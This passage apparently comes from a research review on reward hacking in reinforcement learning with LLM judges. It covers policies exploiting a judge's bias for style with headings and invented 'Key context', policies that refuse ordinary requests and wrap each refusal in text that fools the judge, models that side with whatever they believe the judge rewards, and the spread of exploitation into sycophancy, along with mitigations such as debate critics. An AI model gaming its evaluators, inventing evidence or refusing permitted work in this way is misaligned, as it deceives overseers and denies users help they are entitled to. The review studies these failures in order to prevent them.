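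Su also tracked the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. GPT-4o judged these answers too, so the same bias could raise both scores. The HotpotQA-only run looked normal for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers judged correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

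Su tested the model from the end of training on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, and GPT-4o judged 31.3% of its answers correct. Su doesn't explain why this is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve, so the two figures should be treated separately. The checks below all use fixed samples and can't show how many of the answers behind the 95% were wrong.

GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150 answers in the SimpleQA sample, but a text search found the reference answer or its main words in only 10 (6.7%). About 7 answers were in both groups, so about 85% of the accepted answers didn't contain the reference. The search can miss a correct paraphrase, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. For the same model before training, the search found more matches (8.0%) than GPT-4o accepted (5.3%).

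### Ruling out noise and testing style

To check whether the judge's errors were random, Su had GPT-4o score the same answers five times. The share judged correct stayed between 32% and 34% on SimpleQA and between 49% and 51% on HotpotQA, and between 95% and 97% of answers got the same verdict every time. GPT-4o's errors were consistent, though rescoring the same answers doesn't show whether a second training run would lead to the same exploit.

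On HotpotQA, 59% of the trained model's answers had markdown headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A section of invented "Key context" appeared in 55% of its answers and at most 13% of any other run's. Its answers were also much longer.

Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, and scored them again. In a second version of the test, GPT-5 did the reformatting. GPT-4o was the judge throughout.

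| Model | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on a mix of tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on a mix of tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
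| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the ordinary models' scores every time, by 7 to 17 points, which is good evidence that GPT-4o rewarded style. Su argues that the HotpotQA-only model gained nothing because it had already learned the style the judge scored highest. Three of that model's four results fit this explanation, but GPT-4o's reformatting raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points, almost as much as the other models' scores.

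The test may not isolate style completely. A stronger model that rewrites an answer might correct a fact or remove a sign of doubt, and Su doesn't report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference. Formatting also raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score to only 20%, well short of 31.3%. The invented context may account for some of the gap, since it adds apparent evidence as well as structure. A more direct test would remove the headings and invented context from the trained model's answers and check whether its score fell back to about 5%.

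### A simpler judge prompt

Su's original judge prompt was long, with worked examples and detailed rules for unusual cases. After this episode, Su replaced it with a five-line instruction to check whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. Su has since trained many more models and hasn't seen the problem again.

The long prompt may not have caused the hacking, which was rare even with that prompt. Of the 16 original runs, 12 used the question-answering judge, and only one of those went wrong. If the new prompt made no difference and every later run had the same 1-in-12 risk, the chance of seeing no hacking would be 42% in 10 runs and 18% in 20. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were.

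The new judge also runs at a temperature of 0 instead of 0.5, which makes its verdicts less random, and the later runs used different models, data and prompts. Su uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so an exploit that fools it would still raise both scores. Scoring the original model's answers with the new prompt would show whether the prompt resists this exploit. To find out whether the prompt makes hacking less likely, Su would need to repeat the original training several times with each prompt.

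### Warning signs during training

The strongest warning sign is a judge's score that rises while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. For questions with known answers, that measure can be a simple text search like Su's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) checked a model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics against an answer key that the judge never saw. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter on average, so a developer looking only for longer answers or extra formatting would have missed them.

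When there is no answer key, a developer can look for features that are becoming more common in high-scoring answers. The developer needs to check several points in the run. In one of Wang and colleagues' early trials, a detection agent that compared mainly the first and last steps put the onset at step 631 instead of step 116. A feature may also spread because it makes answers better, so the developer should add it to some answers, remove it from others and check how the judge's scores change.

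A sudden jump in the score is worth investigating, especially if similar runs don't show one. But hacking can also grow gradually, as it did in the format run in CHERRL, so a smooth curve doesn't rule it out.

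## What a trained model carries over to new questions

The model that Su trained on HotpotQA also gained points on SimpleQA, which was not in its training data, so what it learned about the judge was not tied to particular questions. Developers care most about new questions, because users rarely ask the ones in the training set. A judge that rewards a habit can do more damage than one that accepts a single wrong date, because the policy can apply the habit to any question, while the wrong date may affect only one.

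In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) inserted errors by hand into judges, answer keys and artificial rewards, then did 814 training runs with them to find out which errors spread.

### Answering or abstaining

The models had to answer a short factual question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three sets (PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open). The researchers then tested the trained model on about 750 other questions.

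Five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters read each question and answer, without a reference answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. A judge accepted an answer if this probability reached a set threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 80% of the untrained Llama's answers on PopQA, including about half of the wrong ones, and policies trained with it learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers, which required a threshold of 0.98 for the Qwen judge and Llama. At a more moderate "matched" setting, a judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

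About 83% of the untrained Llama's PopQA answers were right, so a judge strict enough to accept only 35% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83 = 58% of the right ones, however much it knows. The judge's biases determine which right answers it rejects.

### Errors about single answers

Policies learned wrong answers that their judges accepted, but mostly for specific training questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

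In a cleaner test, an artificial reward accepted 35% of wrong answers according to a fixed but arbitrary rule that no model could work out. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, which is what chance would give. The policy had memorised the accepted answers, mainly when the same questions came up again. (Each appeared about five times.)

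Correct verdicts on single answers also teach a model little that carries over to new questions. As a baseline for each trained policy, Yue and Vance had the untrained model answer every question 32 times and abstain where its answers agreed least. The baseline abstained as often as the trained policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the baseline. Those trained with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge scored 0.3 points higher, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 higher, but both gains were within the margin of error. Yue and Vance estimate that the knowledge in these three rewards corrected about one in a hundred answers to new questions.

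Even when errors don't carry over from the training questions to new ones, training with a lenient judge can do harm because the policy doesn't learn to abstain. After training with the Qwen judge at its default threshold, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

Evidence from programming, where tests supply the reward instead of a judge, offers some support. The standard tests for some tasks accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, 77 of which an audit had flagged for this flaw, using either the standard tests or a much larger set. The standard tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two versions' pass rates on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. This supports the result only in part, because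 the models showed little sign of learning to exploit the tests and so had little learned exploitation to carry over. The share of accepted programs that were wrong stayed flat, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

### Doubt about a kind of question

Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 0.96 chance of being right, because the threshold was higher.

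Yue and Vance then tested Llama on the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Llama had known 187 of the former-state capitals before training, but afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187. It did so for only 1% of the present-day capitals. With three other strict judges, Llama declined to name 89% to 94% of the former-state capitals it had known. Qwen declined to name between 53% and 82%, depending on the judge.

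Strictness explains part of this loss. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until policies abstained as often as the judge-trained ones, Llama refused about 50% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen about 19%. To isolate the effect of the judge's verdicts on former states, they replaced a judge with a copy of its rejections on the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states. The table shows how many of the unseen questions about former-state capitals each policy refused.

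| Training answers rejected (of 12) | Llama, strict verdicts | Qwen, strict verdicts | Llama, matched verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | Not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | Not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The last column is the most informative because the reward there was about as lenient as the answer key. Each figure in it is the average of three runs. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 13% with the 12 answers accepted, and from 79% to 100% with them rejected.

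GRPO's formula helps explain why so few verdicts can matter. Suppose seven of eight attempts say "Rome" and one says "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", each of those answers gets an advantage of +0.38 and the refusal gets −2.65. If the judge rejects "Rome", the signs reverse, and training strongly reinforces the refusal. Without the 0.5 for abstaining, all eight rewards in this second case would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when only right answers are rewarded and the reward rejects every answer in a domain, training there can do no more than plateau. The loss of the capitals therefore depends on the policy having another response that earns a higher reward.

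The trained policy was also more extreme than its judge. When Llama named the correct capital, the strict OLMo judge rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The Llama trained with this judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. At the matched setting, the same judge rejected 44% of the former-state answers, while its policy refused only 7% of the questions. Llama seems to have turned the judge's varying rejection rates into nearly a yes-or-no rule for each kind of question.

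Besides right answers about former states, the judges had also rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". On a fresh set of questions, Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the country questions to which the untrained model had almost always given the same correct answer. Policies trained with equally frequent random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. At the matched setting, however, the judges caused no more loss than random rejections did.

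### Withheld answers and reassuring averages

The trained models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to name. Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar refusals while a model was writing, so that it had to give its best answer. The Llama trained with the strict Qwen judge then correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused. Across the four judges, the figure was 95% for Llama and 90% for Qwen.

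A developer could easily miss the loss in the overall abstention rate. In the matched version of the 12-verdict experiment, the policy that refused 90% of questions about former-state capitals abstained on 6% of ordinary test questions, while the policy that refused only 5% of the former-state questions abstained on 8%. Only 11 of the 750 test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew, so refusing all 11 would raise the abstention rate by only 1.5 points.

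Strict judges changed which questions policies refused, without increasing the overall number of known answers refused. Judge-trained policies refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. The change appears only when refusals are counted separately for each kind of question.

The loss can also appear at a setting a developer would have good reason to choose. With the Qwen and Mistral judges at the matched setting, Llama earned nearly as much true reward as it did at the default threshold and gave about a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused questions about former-state capitals it had known, 42% of them with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge. These figures are averages, and the five runs with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68%.

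### A vote of five judges

A majority vote removes an error only if most judges don't share it. When one strict judge rejected a correct answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three judges examined also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases, even though the four came from different developers.

Yue and Vance combined all five open judges into a panel and made it as strict as the single judges. The panel rejected 11 of Qwen's 12 correct training answers about former states and 10 of Llama's, even though it separated right from wrong answers better than any of its members. After training with the panel, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known but not been trained on, and Llama refused 95%. A looser panel would have rejected only two of Qwen's 12 answers and four of Llama's, but they didn't train with it, so their result shows only that a strict panel can keep the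 blind spot.

### Form

The form of an answer can carry over to new questions even more easily, since a policy can write a long answer to any question. In one experiment, the reward accepted right answers and most wrong answers of at least five words. Long answers carried over to new questions in all eight runs.

Such a habit can help. With the OLMo judge, Llama began answering NQ-open questions in full sentences, and it correctly answered about a third of the answered questions that it used to get wrong. The researchers read 14 of these answers and found that most were real corrections, though their checker had been lenient in accepting a few.

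Egashira and colleagues tested rewards for particular words on arithmetic questions. Each question appeared only once, so the models couldn't benefit from memorising answers. One reward accepted any response containing "Certainly", and another accepted any response containing "python". The way of answering that came with each word affected accuracy more than the word itself. With "Certainly", the models mostly continued to reason correctly, but their accuracy levelled off lower than in normal training. With "python", they wrote code-like text with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

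Wrongly rejecting answers for their form did much less damage in these experiments. When the reward rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical notation, the policy dropped the notation and eventually reached about the same accuracy. When it rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese. A policy can avoid these rejections by changing its format or language. If the reward instead rejects correct answers about a topic, such as the Ottoman Empire, the policy can only avoid rejection by abstaining, because it can't change what the question is about.

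In ChatGPT, too, a habit rewarded in one setting spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the model had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. A reward meant to encourage the optional "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to answers with these words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

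The habit remained much more common where OpenAI had rewarded it. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The reward may not explain all of the spread, because OpenAI also reused model-written answers as training examples, and some of them mentioned the creatures.

Some features of form are too subtle for a reader to notice. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The reward for each list was the probability that a judge model assigned to it. An instruction or earlier training had given the judge a favourite animal, and the lists couldn't contain the animal's name. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the trained model's own preference shifted towards that animal, compared with a model trained by a judge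 with a different favourite.

The judge's preference had affected which letters or number sizes it scored highly. The average shift was small, changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Their judge scored how probable a text was instead of grading its quality, so the result may not carry over to judges that grade with a rubric.

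### Why patterns spread

Yue and Vance attribute the difference to what the policy can still use when the judge is absent. Training can only choose among answers the policy already gives. On a new question, the policy has its own confidence and what it has learned about kinds of question and forms of answer, but no verdict on that particular answer. An error can spread to new questions if it follows a pattern the policy can recognise in the question or in its own response.

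They put several errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Error in the reward | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| A strict judge's rejections of right answers | 17–27% |
| Accepting wrong answers that judges tend to accept in common | 26% |
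| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting most right answers on chosen kinds of question | 77–87% |

A policy can learn repeatable errors without carrying them over to new questions. The arbitrary rule in the table always gave the same answer the same verdict, so the policy could memorise the rule's errors, but had no pattern that it could apply to other questions. These results complicate the common distinction between random and systematic errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) states that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

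Whether the judge's errors follow a visible pattern seems to matter more than whether they are wrongful acceptances or wrongful rejections. A direct test did not support Yue and Vance's expectation that wrongful rejections would spread more because they are easier to predict from the question.

### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

If a judge's knowledge of individual answers barely carries over to new questions, a developer may not need a knowledgeable judge for this task. Yue and Vance tried a reward based only on the untrained model, with no judge or human labels. They sampled 32 of the model's answers to each training question, and if at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

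Across six combinations of policy and question set, policies trained with this reward scored an average of 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, with a margin of error from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above. The method also preserved most answers about the capitals of former states. Qwen refused 9% of these questions and Llama 11%, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge.

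The near-tie partly reflects a weak answer key on NQ-open, which relied on matching text and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. Four of the six Qwen runs trained with this key ended up answering "I don't know" to every question, and the comparison excludes them. The model's own vote did better than the key on NQ-open, but was 1.2 points behind on average on the other four combinations.

Most of that deficit came from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the vote scored 3.4 points below the key because the model was overconfident. Its answers were right at least half the time only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so requiring only 20 to agree rewarded too many mistakes. Requiring 27 closed the gap, but a developer would need some labelled answers to find that threshold.

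A model's own vote can also penalise the kinds of question the model is less sure about. When all 32 answers had to agree, Llama refused 59% of the questions about former-state capitals. Outside knowledge still helped somewhat, as policies trained with Claude Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own vote, and policies whose judge saw the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher.

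### Other models and other tasks

The main experiments used one training recipe, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and answers of a few words. Yue and Vance trained a small set of added weights with a KL penalty of 0.2, which probably helped contain single-answer errors. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. Three smaller models showed broadly the same pattern, though the judges' doubts spread less.

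It is not clear whether whole categories disappear in open-ended tasks. The researchers looked for such a case among requests that a model could answer or refuse, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in particular categories. The researchers didn't train a model because there was no blind spot for it to learn.

Studies of deliberate or well-developed exploits find that models can carry over behavior as well as wording. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned reward hacking on a small coding task also did it on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and less often on harder problems from LeetCode. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit a coding reward raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on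 sycophancy raised exploitation in coding from 4.2% to 28.3%.

A policy might also learn to follow whatever it believes a judge rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the judge rewarded a particular coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. The measure was

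gap = share using the style when the judge prefers it − share using it when the other authority does

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the judge. The gap grew over the training run, while comparisons between other authorities changed much less. In two further tests, the late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the judge rewarded honesty. If a model with this tendency had some idea of a new judge's preferences, it could adapt to them without having practised on that judge's mistakes.

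## Whether better judges or different training prevent exploitation

Researchers have tested two responses to exploitation, building a judge that is harder to fool and changing the training so that fooling the judge is rewarded less. Stronger judges have helped less than their accuracy on ordinary answers would suggest. Adding a second model that criticizes each answer has worked better, but so far mainly on mathematics problems.

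### Larger judges and judges that reason

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge makes a safer reward if it is larger, or if it reasons before scoring. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 scores from gpt-oss-120b, their reference judge. Some of the smaller judges learned to output only a score. Others learned to reason first, initially by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning with

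reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

An exact match earned 1, and the largest possible error (9 points) earned 0.

The researchers then used these judges to train policies with GRPO, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. At different points in training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored each policy's answers to new prompts.

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the top score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters.

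Two common precautions, rubrics and a KL penalty, also failed to prevent reward hacking with the 14-billion-parameter judge. In one test, the reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the smaller judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when scoring policies during theirs. In the other, the researchers added a KL penalty at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policies hacked the reward at every strength.

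Reasoning judges did not solve the problem, although scores at first suggested they had. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions earned rising scores from the reference judge as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers of one Llama policy, they found that it refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, and surrounded each refusal with text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

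The judges already had instructions to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate them. The researchers tried several changes to the reference judge's prompt, including rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still gave the answers high scores.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 judges each model's answers against those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy has only 8 billion parameters but scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also learned to mislead GPT-4.1, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower,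 so the result depends partly on the starting model.

### Why agreement didn't predict safety

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the reference judge. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for identical scores and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Result according to the reference judge |
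|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High scores |

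The judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the reference judge gave very different scores to the policies trained with them.

One reason is that the researchers measured agreement on 738 existing answers from various other models, whereas training produces new answers and reinforces the ones the judge overrates. Suppose a judge agrees with the reference on 999 of 1,000 ordinary answers but gives a 9 to the remaining one, which deserves a 0. A policy that discovers this exception can still write every answer that way.

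Agreement with a reference judge includes agreement with its mistakes. The judges that copied the reference judge's reasoning may have picked up its weaknesses too, which would explain why the same answers fooled both. The other judges seem to have had weaknesses that the reference judge didn't share.

The reasoning judges' failure is harder to catch. A developer who checks a policy with a stronger judge would notice if its scores diverged from the training judge's, as they did with the judges that didn't reason. With the reasoning judges, the two scores rose together, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

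In the same paper, policies trained with judges that reasoned longer (an average of 982 tokens, rather than 43 or 200) received higher scores from the reference judge. But the highest-scoring policies had learned to fool the reference judge, so these scores don't establish that longer reasoning by the training judges led to better answers.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A judge can also provide a poor reward by giving too many answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the share of answer pairs in a group with tied rewards. If six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%. GRPO can't reinforce the best of the six tied answers more than the worst, and a group in which all eight are tied provides no learning signal.

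The researchers trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable gpt-oss-20b. With two policies, two judges and four sets of test questions, they could compare any two ways of judging 16 times.

In one comparison, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight training settings and led to better policies in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That total is weak evidence, since coin flips would do at least as well 23% of the time. But with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings won seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts when checked against three larger models. (The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating can be partly right and a true-or-false verdict can't.)

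Other results suggest that ties are only a rough guide to a judge's usefulness. When gpt-oss-20b gave verdicts without explanations, 69% of one policy's answer pairs on medical questions were tied early in training, compared with 35% when it explained each verdict first. In 39% of the groups, every answer got the same reward. Yet the policy trained on verdicts without explanations scored slightly higher on both sets of medical test questions, by 0.001 and 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

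Developers can save money by asking the judge about all the criteria at once, but this made Qwen2.5-3B a more lenient judge, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list. For one policy training on science questions, the share of groups with no difference in reward rose from 3% to 34%. Across both judges, policies did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons when the criteria were judged together.

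Whether a judge should give its verdict before or after its explanation may depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues got the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict first, and the advantage was clearest for the weaker judge. They suggest that a weak judge that explains first may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) found the opposite with a newer and more capable judge that scored code from 1 to 5. Putting the explanation first raised the share of scores that exactly matched the reference from 42.6% to 51.9%. The difference was only five of the 54 code directories, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. Wahi had also rewritten the judge's instructions four times, tightening definitions and capping the scores of code with certain defects, but none of these versions improved on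 the original match rate of 46.3%.

Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their final grader, the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool. The policies Zhang and colleagues trained may not have found a way to fool it, but a higher score from this grader doesn't prove that an answer is better.

### Judging research proposals

A rubric helps only if someone can write down what a good answer should contain. This is hard for a research proposal, whose value depends partly on whether an untested idea will work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, to measure how well models judge such work. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses only the judgments they reported being strongly confident in.

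Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with these judgments 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model they report, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model was clearly worse than the estimate for people and barely distinguishable from guessing.

A judge that is right 60% of the time could still be somewhat useful as a reward if its errors were random. If it instead favored proposals with ambitious language, for example, the policy could learn to write those. TASTE's labels record what experts preferred before anyone had done the research, so a judge could match them perfectly and still favor projects that fail.

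### Training judges on examples of bias

Developers who know which features sway a judge can also train it to resist them. Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They then had GPT-4o write additional worse answers, each with subtle errors and a feature that tends to attract judges, such as a confident tone or elaborate formatting. For biases that come from outside the answers, such as a claim about what most people prefer, they changed the other text the judge read.

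GPT-4o also checked whether the original answer was still the best and rejected 11.9% of the new examples. Since GPT-4o was checking its own work, the researchers repeated the check with a model from another developer, which made the same decision 83.7% of the time.

The training differed for the two types of judge. Judges that write out their verdicts first imitated examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then earned a reward of 1 for each correct verdict in reinforcement learning. Reward models learned to increase

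e^(2 × score of the better answer) / sum of e^(2 × score) over all the answers

where the sum includes the better answer, the original worse answer and the new ones written by GPT-4o. This fraction approaches 1 as the better answer pulls ahead of all the others.

The researchers tested the judges on their 12 kinds of bias. (Only nine of these apply to reward models, which read one answer at a time.)

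| Judge | Training | Correct verdicts lost to bias | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | With bias examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
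| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | With bias examples | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | With bias examples | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The bias examples cut the losses by about half for the judge with written verdicts and by nearly two-thirds or more for the reward models. Most of the improvement came from the examples themselves, since adding them to the Qwen reward model's ordinary training method reduced its losses from 33.3% to 14.4%. But accuracy on the original pairs fell by one to three points, and agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench fell by about three to four points.

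The last column shows that after training with bias examples, all three judges were more accurate on the biased pairs than on the originals, which may be a problem. If they had learned to ignore formatting, adding it to the worse answer shouldn't have made that answer easier to reject. The judges probably learned to count such features against an answer. This rule would score well because the feature appeared in the worse answer in most of the tests, as it did in the training examples.

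A policy trained with such a judge might stop using headings even in a lease summary, where they help readers. To test whether the judges have overcorrected, a developer could add the same features to the better answers and check whether the judges' accuracy falls.

The method also requires a list of biases, and a policy may find a weakness that nobody thought to include. Resistance to the 12 tested biases is therefore useful, but, like agreement on existing answers, it doesn't establish that a judge is safe to train against.

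### Adding a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, left the judge unchanged and gave it an opponent's criticism to read. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and "debate" was proposed in 2018 to help a weak judge supervise stronger models. The experiment, at Google DeepMind, used difficult mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used only for measurement and didn't show to the judge.

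For each problem, training worked as follows:

1. A model in the role of "Alice" writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of "Bob", reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in Alice's favor, and Bob's reward is the rest. If six verdicts favor Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

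Alice and Bob are two roles trained on the same weights. Alice learns to write solutions that survive criticism, and Bob learns to find flaws in Alice's latest solutions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. It is smaller than the policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that soon became better than the judge at solving the problems.

The baseline was the same training without Bob. The researchers also did one run with rewards from the answer key, to see how much the policy could improve with accurate feedback.

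They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of them and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. It is correct 70% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.15 because it accepts nearly every answer.

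### What the critic changed

Without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while its MCC fell steadily, and accuracy against the answer key rose and then declined. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there.

| Reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

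The critic closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The two-point improvement is modest, and the researchers acknowledge that their calculation overstates its certainty because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy with the critic didn't fall after its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would have difficulty identifying the baseline's best version.

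Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so the policy had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower training alone probably doesn't explain the higher peak. A baseline run with the same reduced learning rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

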